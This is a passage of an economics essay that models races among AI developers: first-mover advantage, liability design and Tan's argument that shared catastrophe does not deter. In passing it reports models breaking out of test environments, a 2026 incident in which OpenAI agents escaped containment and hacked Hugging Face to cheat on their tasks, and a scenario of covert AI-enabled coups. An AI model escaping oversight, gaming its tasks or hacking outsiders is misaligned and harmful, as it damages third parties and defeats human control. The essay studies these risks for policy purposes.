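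A race can start even if the first developer would not win everything. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. If only one releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps a share k of the market after the other enters, where k is between a half and the whole.

Suppose the market is worth 1 in each of two periods, and each firm's product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe release costs a firm 5 if it is alone in the market, or 2.5 if both firms released and split the customers. The firms use similar technology, so the chance that both products are safe is 72%, compared with 64% if the risks were independent. Testing for one period reveals any danger. A firm that releases early and alone loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), so the two firms together would do best to wait.

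With these numbers, a firm whose rival waits gains 0.72 × (k − 0.5) in the second period by going early, but loses 0.2. If its rival also goes early, the gain is the same but the loss is only 0.1. Both firms therefore go early if an early mover would keep more than about 78% of the market, and both wait if it would keep less than about 64%. Between those figures, each goes early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. A firm might join such a race even if it could expect as much as a third of the market as a follower.

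### Decisive strategic advantage

Some people expect the first state or company with artificial general intelligence (AGI) to win far more than a market. They think it could use AGI to dominate everyone else, and the others would never catch up. The political scientist James Fearon examines the military version of this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang among the many works that compare AI's military effects to those of nuclear weapons. Späth also describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post", although open models keep the technology within reach of other countries.

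To dominate, the leader would have to reach AGI first and turn it into usable power before a rival caught up, and that power would have to work against an opponent trying to defeat it. If the opponent had nuclear weapons, the leader would also need to prevent retaliation almost perfectly, since even a few surviving weapons could destroy the leader's cities.

Fearon thinks this last requirement is nearly impossible to meet. A disarming first strike depends on a huge number of things going right, and nobody can test it in advance. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, and choose at random among its options so that no intelligence could predict its choice. If the attacker's missile defenses became perfect, the defender could smuggle weapons into the attacker's country. Fearon concludes that a decisive first-mover advantage is too unlikely to justify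 an intensive arms race.

The argument is persuasive for attempts to invade or coerce a nuclear power. It applies less to countries without nuclear weapons, or to a leader that simply grew much richer than everyone else. Fearon concedes that an AGI able to brainwash or extort a country's leaders would defeat the defenses the chapter describes, though nuclear weapons might then be one of the smaller concerns.

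A developer might also lose its lead before it could use it. Others could reach the same point within months, or steal the weights and avoid the cost of training. Rivals have quickly imitated past models, which supports this objection, but the companies that built those models were trying to sell them. A developer that believed it was close to a decisive advantage would have good reason to hide its best system and guard it more carefully.

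A rival that could not catch up might try sabotage. In the same collection, Karl Mueller considers attacks on AGI projects, ranging from military strikes to cyberattacks and assassination. Many could remain covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. A leader would therefore have to protect its people and data centers while it was turning its lead into power.

A company's own government could also shut it down. The US government had Fable 5 taken offline within hours. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes how the head of an AI project might overcome this obstacle with an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person, possibly including robot and drone armies. That scenario requires armed forces that already depend on AI, so it is less a prize for the first company to reach AGI than a danger that would grow as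 governments handed control to AI.

If decisive advantage were real, it would make the race more extreme than an ordinary winner-take-all market. Suppose the loser gets nothing and also loses 50 it already had. Leading is then better than following whenever 25x − 100 exceeds −50, so the racers invest at x = 2. The winner pays 100 for a project worth 50. Both players end up 50 worse off than if neither had been able to invest, but neither can safely hold back alone.

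### What developers believe

Developers choose their speed according to the prize they expect, which may differ greatly from the actual prize. Mueller makes a similar point about states. A government might attack a rival's AGI project because it fears that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, even if AGI never could.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of what one developer expects. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believed this would place a high value on a large early lead. But a prospectus has to warn investors about many risks, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks this outcome is. Anthropic's enormous commitments for computing power are also ambiguous, because a company might make them if it expects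 one winner or if it expects a growing market with room for several.

A mistaken belief can start a race by itself. Suppose two investors would each earn 0.8x once both have invested, but both think the follower gets nothing. They invest at 4 instead of 6.67. The leader's position is then worth −8, because it invested too early and will lose a fifth of its income when the follower arrives. The follower discovers that it can still enter profitably, and its position is worth 16. An investor who had known this would have preferred to let its rival go first.

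## Who pays when a rushed system fails

In the standard game, an investor that moves too soon risks losing the 100 it paid and some of the income it would have earned by waiting. A developer that releases an AI system too soon can also harm people who had no say in the decision. The more of that harm the developer expects to pay for, the stronger its reason to wait.

### Costs to the developer and costs to others

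Some costs of rushing already fall on the developer. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it lost 19 days of sales and had to train a stricter filter. A developer may also have to repeat an expensive training run, or lose business customers who can leave at short notice. Courts can also order it to pay damages. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as part of Google's own business.

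Other losses fall on outsiders. Choi and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. If criminals had used Fable 5 to write code exploiting a software flaw, as Amazon's researchers did, the owners of the attacked computers would have borne most of the loss.

Malfunctions have already harmed outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her as saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also cite models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and a summer of incidents involving several AI agents at once. Both sources are campaigning for regulation, but both describe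 events that have already happened. Some of the harm came from models still in testing, so postponing a release does not by itself protect outsiders.

If many banks and hospitals relied on the same model, one flaw could cause a systemic failure, disrupting them all on the same day. The developer would lose customers, but the harm to patients and depositors would be greater.

### What the law makes developers pay

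Liability law can move these costs back to the developer. A stranger harmed by a company usually sues for negligence, and must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing and the victim would bear the loss, whereas under strict liability the developer would still have to pay.

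No federal statute in the United States settles who pays when a rushed system fails. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the Trump administration wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts say existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who should pay. For example, the developer and the business that deployed the agent could blame each other.

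California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They do more to reveal risks than to compensate victims. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act bases frontier developers' obligations on their models' computing power and capabilities, as well as how customers use them.

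The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives are sponsoring, would go further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This fits a model that hacks a stranger's company on its own initiative better than it fits misuse, because a criminal who uses a model to attack someone intends the result. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release at least six more models in that time.

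Congress has other liability proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The RISE Act of 2025 would instead have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models and kept those details up to date, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

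A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm and void contracts that shift the cost to others. Developers that publish a model's weights, and so can no longer withdraw it, would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

Fines for breaking safety rules may be too small to change a developer's plans. A July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, summarized by her office (2026), capped civil penalties at $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to restrict a model. That is about 8% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The bill also made willful violations a crime, which might worry executives more.

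### How much a developer should pay

Choi and colleagues work out how much liability would give a developer the right incentive to wait. They start with one firm and two periods. If the firm's system is safe, the firm earns a profit B in each period that the system is on the market, and its customers gain C. If the system is unsafe, it causes a disaster in the period when the firm releases it. The disaster costs society D, of which the firm pays L.

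The firm can release the system immediately and withdraw it if there is a disaster, which prevents any further harm. Or it can test the system privately in the first period and release it in the second if the test finds no problem. The test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a real danger.

Let λ be the chance that the system is unsafe, B the firm's profit over one period if it is safe, and L the firm's loss if it causes a disaster. Over a single period, an untested release earns the firm (1 − λ)B − λL on average, which is positive if λ is below B/(B + L). The firm would accept a risk of up to 50% if a disaster would cost it one period's profit, and up to about 17% if a disaster would cost it five periods' profit.

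A firm may also release a system that it expects to lose money on in the first period, because it can sell the system again in the second period if it turns out to be safe and stop if it doesn't. If no test is available, the firm weights the two periods equally, and L equals B, it would accept up to a 67% risk that the system is unsafe. Testing first can be better, but only if the test catches more than half of unsafe systems. With a weaker test, the firm either releases at once or never does.

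Society would count the customers' gains and the whole of the damage, so a release is worth (1 − λ)(B + C) − λD to it. The firm makes the same choice as society would if

L/D = B/(B + C)

The developer should pay the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. (Choi and colleagues set B to 1 and write this as L = D/(1 + C).) Suppose customers gain twice as much as the developer earns. The developer keeps a third of the benefit, so it should pay a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would sometimes hold back a system that was worth releasing.

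This result assumes that someone can estimate both C and D. It also means that if the worst-case damage becomes ten times as large, the developer's expected liability must become ten times as large.

### From racing to hesitating

A rival can undermine these incentives even when liability is set correctly. In the two-firm version of the model, firms that release together split the market and any losses, while a firm that releases a safe system early and alone keeps the larger share of the market. Test results stay private, but the firms' systems are similar and the result of a release is public, so each firm can learn about its own system by watching its rival's release.

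The following values come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas. The two systems are identical, so either both are safe or both are unsafe. One period's profit is 100, a disaster costs 100 in liability, both periods count equally, and a firm that goes early and alone keeps 75% of the market.

| Chance that the systems are unsafe | Unsafe systems that the test catches | Each, if both release now | Firm that releases alone | Firm that waits while its rival releases | Each, if both test first |
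|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | 17.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| 63% | 75% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 75% | 95% | −12.5 | −31.3 | 6.3 | 8.8 |

At a 55% risk, the two firms would do best together by both testing first, earning 19.8 each. But if one tests first, the other can earn 23.8 by releasing now. If one releases now, the other earns 17.5 by also releasing and only 11.3 by testing first. Each firm therefore releases immediately whatever it expects its rival to do, and both earn 17.5. The early mover's larger market share causes this premature release.

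At a 63% risk and with a weaker test, the firms make the opposite mistake, and too few enter the market in the first period. If both released now, each would earn 5.5, slightly more than the 4.7 from testing, because the test misses a quarter of unsafe systems. But a firm that releases alone earns only 1.8, while its rival can earn 9.3 by waiting to learn from that release whether its own system is safe. Both firms therefore test.

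At a 75% risk, an immediate release loses money whether one firm or both attempt it, so both firms test first, as they would if they were cooperating.

The outcome at a given risk depends on the quality of the test and on how similar the systems are. With the same profits, liability and market share, an immediate release is profitable on average at risks below 50%, so even cooperating firms would not wait. Premature release can happen at risks between 50% and 60%, and too little entry between 60% and 73%. Above 73%, neither happens. These ranges assume that the firms coordinate on waiting when both waiting and racing are equilibria. If they fear that their rival won't wait, they may also race at some of the higher risks.

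The more similar the firms' systems are, the more a firm can learn from its rival's release, which encourages it to wait. But similarity also means that if one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firm can expect to face a competitor and has more to gain by getting ahead of it. A good test encourages racing, because a firm that trusts its own test has less to learn from its rival. With identical systems and the numbers above, the firms race too early only if the test catches more than about 82% of unsafe systems.

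Choi and colleagues measure these mistakes against what would be best for the two firms together. That outcome is also best for society if the firms pay the right share of the harm. If a disaster would do far more damage than they pay for, society would normally be better off if neither firm released early, so the hesitation at 63% would be welcome. Even when competition causes no distortion, both firms may release a dangerous system after a test that society would consider inadequate.

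Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability correctly and then reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting open-weight models. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they suggest direct regulation. Extra liability could also work in some cases. In the earlier example with a perfect test and a 20% risk, suppose an early mover would keep 90% of the market. The firms would race if a disaster cost the early mover five times one period's profit, but both would wait if it cost seven times that profit.

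The model fits Fable 5 better than it fits the cases that worry people most. It assumes that a firm can always withdraw an unsafe system, that the danger becomes apparent within one period, and that testing harms nobody. But a system might behave well long enough to gain a large market and then fail. An early release would then reveal much less than the model assumes, and could falsely reassure a rival that waited to see the result.

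### Systems that become safer with time

In that model, waiting reveals whether a system is safe but does not improve it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", assumes instead that developers steadily improve their systems and that better systems do less harm. Two developers each choose when to release, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market.

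Qi divides the loss from early release into two parts. The safety externality is the loss that arises because even a monopolist ignores the harm to others and so releases somewhat too early. The preemption distortion is the further loss from competitors releasing earlier still. In the main example, where the first developer to release gets 70% of the market, the best release time for society is 2.64 units. A monopolist would release at 2.40 and competitors release at 0.38.

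Preemption causes more than 99% of the loss in this example, because by 2.40 the harm from a release has fallen to less than 1% of its original level. A tax equal to the harm delays the release to 0.78 and closes 54% of the welfare gap. The rest of the gap remains because a developer that pays the tax still gains by releasing before its rival. A minimum safety standard can close the whole gap if the regulator knows where to set it.

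These figures assume that both developers release at 0.38, which is doubtful. With Qi's numbers, a developer would earn about 40% more by letting its rival go first and releasing its own system at 2.40. One leader and one follower, as in the standard preemption game, is therefore a more plausible outcome, and the loss to society would be about half as large. The doubt about simultaneous release also weakens Qi's claim that the model explains why four developers released frontier models between November 12 and 24, 2025.

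Qi's result on compulsory waiting periods has a similar problem. Qi concludes that a wait would make systems less safe, because developers would have to freeze their systems during it and would rush to submit them earlier. But in the paper's formula, a fixed wait reduces the value of every submission date by the same proportion, so it gives developers no reason to submit earlier. A real review also wouldn't have to freeze development. Anthropic improved Fable 5's safeguards while the model was offline.

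It is useful to separate harm to others from the pressure to be first, because a policy can correct the first problem and leave much of the second. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding that setting liability correctly does not always stop a race. But Qi is less optimistic about open-weight models. If a slower developer is about to publish a model that will reduce everyone's profits, the leader may release sooner to earn what it can beforehand.

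### Damage too large to pay for

A developer cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it limits the liability that Choi and colleagues' condition requires.

Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion can earn $10 billion from a new system, and its customers would gain another $20 billion. The developer gets a third of the total benefit, so it should pay a third of the harm. If an accident causes $300 billion of damage, it would owe $100 billion, which it can afford. But if the damage exceeds $1.5 trillion, its share would exceed its assets.

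If the possible damage were $10 trillion, an untested release would be worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster were below 0.3%. The developer, which can lose at most $500 billion, would accept a chance of almost 2%. If the possible damage rose to $100 trillion, society's limit would fall to 0.03%, but the developer's would not change. Making the developer legally liable for many trillions of dollars would not change its limit either, because it could still lose no more than $500 billion.

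A weaker developer would take even greater risks. With assets of only $20 billion, it would accept a 33% chance of disaster for the same profit. A company that expected to go bankrupt if it lost the race would have almost nothing left for a court to take. Victims might also have to share the company's assets with its lenders and suppliers.

Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large accidents. An insurer could charge riskier developers more and require them to test their systems before insuring them. Developers would have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. Insurers have limited funds, however. They normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but similar AI systems could fail together. They also have no past claims to use in pricing coverage for a catastrophe that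 has never happened.

A government could instead charge developers for the risk before anything goes wrong, as Qi's tax does. A 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 billion, which the developer in the example could pay, though it could never pay for the disaster itself. But someone has to estimate that probability. Choi and colleagues cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that such a tax does not produce the best outcome because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risks. The SAFE AI Act would create safety standards and emergency powers to stop a release. These do not depend on the developer's ability to pay, but they still require regulators to recognize the danger in time.

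Liability fails if a catastrophe destroys the institutions that enforce it. A developer can expect to pay for an accident that kills 50 people, and might go bankrupt after one that wrecks a national power grid. If its system killed everyone or brought down the government, no court would be left to hear the case. The amount it could expect to pay would rise with the damage, level off at the value of its assets, and fall to zero in the worst cases. In those cases, only the harm to its own owners and employees could deter it.

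## When everyone bears the loss: the argument that catastrophe does not deter

Tan argues that in a race, the people who run AI companies would not be careful even about a catastrophe that would kill them too. The risk to their own lives, which doesn't depend on any court being able to punish them, would therefore not deter them. In Tan's model, which first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region* and was revised in May 2026, developers ignore even their own share of a shared catastrophe because each expects to suffer the same loss if its rival deploys first.

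### How the loss cancels

Tan's players are two states, the United States and China, although the same payoffs could describe two companies. Each can deploy AGI once, and the game ends when one of them does. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe. The follower receives a share S of the value, and a catastrophe costs each player D. The payoffs are

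Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Racing players deploy at the preemption threshold, where L = F, and setting the two payoffs equal removes the loss from the calculation. The players therefore deploy when

V = I/(π(1 − 2S))

which does not depend on D at all.

Suppose an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 90% chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing, and each player would lose 500 in a catastrophe. A 10% risk is within the range of published estimates. Tan cites estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk and from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a median of 5% from a survey of AI researchers.

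Each player then expects to lose 50 from catastrophe (10% of 500), no matter who deploys. Leading is worth 0.9V − 60 and following is worth −50, so leading is better once V exceeds 11.1. At that point the leader's expected winnings of 10 only just cover its costs, and both players are 50 worse off than if AGI did not exist.

### Three thresholds

A developer that had no rival would not deploy at 11.1. It would want at least to break even after counting its own expected loss from catastrophe, which requires

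V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

or 66.7 in the example. Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold and this break-even threshold the "suicide region". A player there expects to lose by deploying, but expects to lose more by letting its rival deploy. At a value of 40, for example, leading costs 24 on average and following costs 50.

The social threshold is higher again, because it counts the losses of both players:

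V = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

This comes to 122.2. So even a developer that waited until it broke even would deploy too early, because it would ignore the harm to the other developer.

If the catastrophe became twice as bad, costing each player 1,000, the break-even threshold would rise to 122.2 and the social threshold to 233.3. The racers would still deploy at 11.1. (Proposition 3 in the May draft has a sign reversed here. The gap that grows with D is the break-even threshold minus the preemption threshold, which goes from 55.6 to 111.1.)

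Tan's social threshold is also too low for the world as a whole, because it counts only the two racers' losses. If everyone else together lost eight times as much as each racer, the threshold would be 566.7. Two companies would bear a much smaller share of a global catastrophe than the one-fifth in this example, so the gap between their thresholds and society's would be even larger. On the other hand, V leaves out whatever customers would gain beyond the price they pay.

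### Which assumption does the work

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Version of the example | Racers deploy at | Leader breaks even at | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player loses 500 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 122.2 |
| Each player loses 1,000 | 11.1 | 122.2 | 233.3 |
| Only the leader loses 500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Each loses 500, and the leader owes a further 1,000 | 122.2 | 177.8 | 122.2 |
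| Each loses 500, and the follower gets 5/11 of the prize | 122.2 | 122.2 | 122.2 |

In the third row, the catastrophe is the same size but only the leader bears it, so the follower can stay safe by waiting. The loss no longer cancels out, and the racers hold off until deployment is worthwhile for its own sake.

Tan uses the same formula to describe nuclear deterrence. A country that does not attack survives, so striking first becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan argues that this logic fails for AGI because Washington and Beijing would share the risk of extinction, while only one of them could win the prize.

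However, Tan compares attacking with continued peace in the nuclear case, but compares deploying with letting the rival deploy in the AGI case. A country that was certain its enemy was about to attack would also expect terrible losses whatever it did, so the prospect of catastrophe would deter it much less. Conversely, a developer that expected its rival to hold back would avoid an expected loss of 50 by waiting. The expected loss from catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if a developer assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan's equations contain no payoff for the case in which nobody does, so they cannot rule out that mutual restraint is also stable.

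Liability must be surprisingly large to undo the cancellation. Economists would normally charge the leader 500, the harm to the other player, because the leader already bears its own loss. But a racing leader also ignores its own loss, so it will wait for the social threshold only if it owes 2D, or 1,000. Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends smaller amounts aimed at disasters that people would survive. Even the full amount would only postpone the race. At 122.2 the leader still expects to lose 50, because liability has raised its break-even point to 177.8.

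Tan also proposes sharing the prize, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. In the example, the follower must receive 5/11 of the value, or about 45%, to raise the racers' threshold to the social one. Smaller shares raise it much less, and if the follower receives a quarter, the racers deploy at 22.2. D has no effect on that figure either, so it cancels even when the race is not winner-take-all. Winner-take-all payoffs lower the threshold, and the shared loss keeps it from rising with the danger.

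Sharing the prize seems to slow the race more in Tan's model than in the standard preemption game. Tan's follower receives its share without spending anything, so if the shares were equal, nobody would ever pay 10 to go first. In the standard game, the follower has to make its own investment, and the racers still invested at 5.33 when the split was equal. Sharing profits with a rival that has built nothing would slow a race much more than leaving room for it in the market.

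There is also some doubt about how people respond to a private loss. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move paid more and advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Raising it from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move.

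Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, whereas the comparison between 60% and 90% was planned in advance. The setback applied only to players who won or tied, so those who had fallen behind had less to fear from it. The difference between the 10% group and the other two was larger, which suggests that private risk may deter people up to a point. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on racers to wait for exactly 66.7.

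### Believing oneself safer

So far both players have thought AGI equally safe in either's hands. Suppose instead that a developer believes its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If it deploys an AGI that is worth nothing, it pays 10 and expects to lose 50 from catastrophe. If it lets its rival go first, it expects to lose 100. It would rather deploy the worthless AGI. With a follower's share of zero, Tan's formula for the threshold becomes

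V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self

which gives −44.4. A negative threshold means that the developer would deploy whatever the AGI was worth. It would take much less than ten percentage points to produce this result. A developer that thought itself just two points safer would already have a threshold of zero.

The size of the catastrophe matters again here, but a larger one increases the incentive to go first. If D doubles to 1,000, the threshold falls to −100. The developers most worried about disaster are then the most eager to go first, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan calls this the saviour's trap and sees it in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who have each presented his company as a safer alternative to someone else.

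Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. This worry is partly about who would hold power, as well as whose system would be more likely to fail. The concern about power has a similar effect in the equations, because it makes following worse, but a Chinese developer could not remove it by adopting better safety methods.

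The trap depends on the developers disagreeing about which is safer. Suppose both accept that one has a 90% chance of success and the other 80%. The less safe developer expects to lose only 50 if the safer one leads, so it would not want to go first until the value reached 75. The safer developer knows this and can wait for its own break-even point of 66.7 without fear of preemption. A real difference in safety that both could verify would therefore reduce the pressure to race, much as a known difference in costs did in the standard game. Tan suggests that rational differences in safety investment could produce the trap, but that seems doubtful unless each developer also overrates its own work or underrates the other's.

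### What the model leaves out

Tan begins with the puzzle that the United States and China are investing in AI faster than ever, although such an uncertain future should make waiting valuable. In the model, the value of AGI moves randomly, with a drift and a volatility, like demand in the standard game. But neither the drift nor the volatility appears in any of the thresholds, which compare the players' payoffs at a single moment and contain no option value. Tan acknowledges this in the May draft and leaves estimating the value of waiting to later work.

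The omission doesn't affect the preemption threshold in a winner-take-all race, where the option to wait is worthless anyway. But it makes the other two thresholds too low. With the interest rate and volatility of the earlier example, the option exponent is 2, and a developer without a rival would wait until AGI was worth 133.3, twice the break-even value. A planner acting for both players would wait until 244.4. The players therefore lose more from racing than Tan's figures suggest.

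The omission also changes what the model can explain. The racers would deploy at 11.1 even if D were zero, so the winner-take-all prize alone is enough to explain fast investment. Tan's contribution is to show that adding a catastrophe to such a race need not restore caution.

The follower can never deploy in this model, because the game ends with the first deployment. In reality, a follower might see that the leader's AGI was safe and then consider deploying its own. If it held back, nobody would add a second danger, so the expected loss of 50 from deploying would count in full, and the second AGI would have to be worth 66.7 to the follower to justify deployment. Fear of catastrophe could therefore deter the second deployment even though it did nothing to deter the first, unless a third developer was about to deploy anyway. This matters for companies that release a series of models, each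 of which may carry its own risk.

Safety in the model depends only on how much time has passed:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is the speed of learning. If ten years of research make AGI 90% safe, 13 years make it about 95% safe and 20 years 99%. Both developers learn at the same rate, and neither can learn faster by spending more or fall behind by cutting corners. Yet Tan's own evidence of a race includes OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which was working on how to control very capable AI. That was a choice about effort as well as timing.

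In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms' central choice is how to divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows them down. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains, as Tan does, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The finding that firms may race at an expected loss therefore doesn't depend on Tan's crude account of safety.

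The policy conclusions are less similar. Tan expects voluntary agreements to pause to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. The difference makes sense given the choices available to firms. If a developer can only choose whether to deploy first, holding back lets its rival win, but if firms can choose how hasty to be, one that slows down also reduces the pressure on the others.

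Tan lists other limits, including the assumptions that there are only two players and that a catastrophe would harm both equally. The cancellation does not depend on either assumption. With more players, each still compares leading with letting someone else lead. If their losses differ, each player's own loss, D, still appears in both of its payoffs.

The argument would have a more serious problem if a player lost more by causing a catastrophe than by suffering one. After a disaster that people survived, the responsible company might lose its customers and its executives might go to prison, while its rivals suffered only the general damage. If the leader lost an extra 50 by causing the disaster, the racers would wait until 16.7 instead of 11.1. Deterrence would increase in proportion to this extra loss.

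### Warning shots

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would change little, although some people hope it would frighten developers into slowing down before a worse one happened. Tan's examples of such a warning shot include a market crash caused by a trading agent and a power system that cuts off hospitals to balance the grid. A warning shot might convince the players that D is 1,000 rather than 500, but they would still deploy at 11.1. If each thought itself safer than the other, they would hurry even more. A warning shot would help only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

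This treats the disaster as information only about how bad a catastrophe would be, but the disaster would probably also change people's views of how likely one is. Suppose it lowered both players' estimates of the chance of safety from 90% to 50%. They would then wait until 20, because an AGI that fails earns its owner nothing. But the break-even threshold would rise from 66.7 to 520, so they would be more cautious but still not nearly cautious enough.

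An incident in the summer of 2026 partly tests the argument that catastrophe does not deter. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. His essay gives the incident as one of two reasons to slow the pace at which AI improves, the other being that AI has been speeding up its own development.

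Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with the essay within a day of its publication in September. One might expect less of a reaction if catastrophic risk had no effect on a race. Amodei also urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. A company that followed this advice would avoid the saviour's trap, in which an accident at a rival becomes another reason to beat that rival.

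But no company offered to slow down alone. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking by itself was giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would require agreement among companies and help from governments. Martin compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees, arguing for an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China.

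The cancellation argument can explain both the appeals and the lack of unilateral restraint. When D rises from 500 to 1,000, racers still deploy at 11.1, but each expects to lose 100 instead of 50. An agreement that neither will deploy becomes twice as valuable to them, but neither has more reason to wait without one. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the University of Chicago article that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

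It is too early to say whether the Hugging Face incident will lead to such rules. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. If it does pass one, it will be hard to know how much the incident contributed, because AI progress was accelerating at the same time and would have alarmed people anyway.

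## Whether a shared catastrophe can make restraint stable

Tan's equations leave out what happens if both developers wait. In the earlier example, with AGI worth 40 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 500, leading is worth −24 and following −50. If neither deploys, neither loses anything, so a developer that expects its rival to wait should wait too.

### The reply to a rival that waits

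The following table adds the case in which both developers try to deploy at the same moment, and a coin toss decides which of them succeeds and pays the cost. Waiting is the better choice if the chance that the rival will wait is above the value in the last column.

| Value of AGI | Deploy while the rival waits | Both try to deploy | Wait while the rival deploys | Both wait | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
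| 20 | −42 | −46 | −50 | 0 | 9% |
| 40 | −24 | −37 | −50 | 0 | 35% |
| 60 | −6 | −28 | −50 | 0 | 79% |
| 40, with a loss of 1,000 each | −74 | −87 | −100 | 0 | 15% |

In every row, a developer should deploy if its rival will deploy and wait if its rival will wait. This is a coordination game, so both restraint and racing can be stable. Developers who expect each other to deploy will race, as Tan argues, but the same developers could also both wait, which would leave them both better off.

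At a value of 40, doubling the loss from the catastrophe lowers the confidence that a developer needs in its rival from 35% to 15%. A more valuable prize raises the confidence needed.

### When restraint unravels

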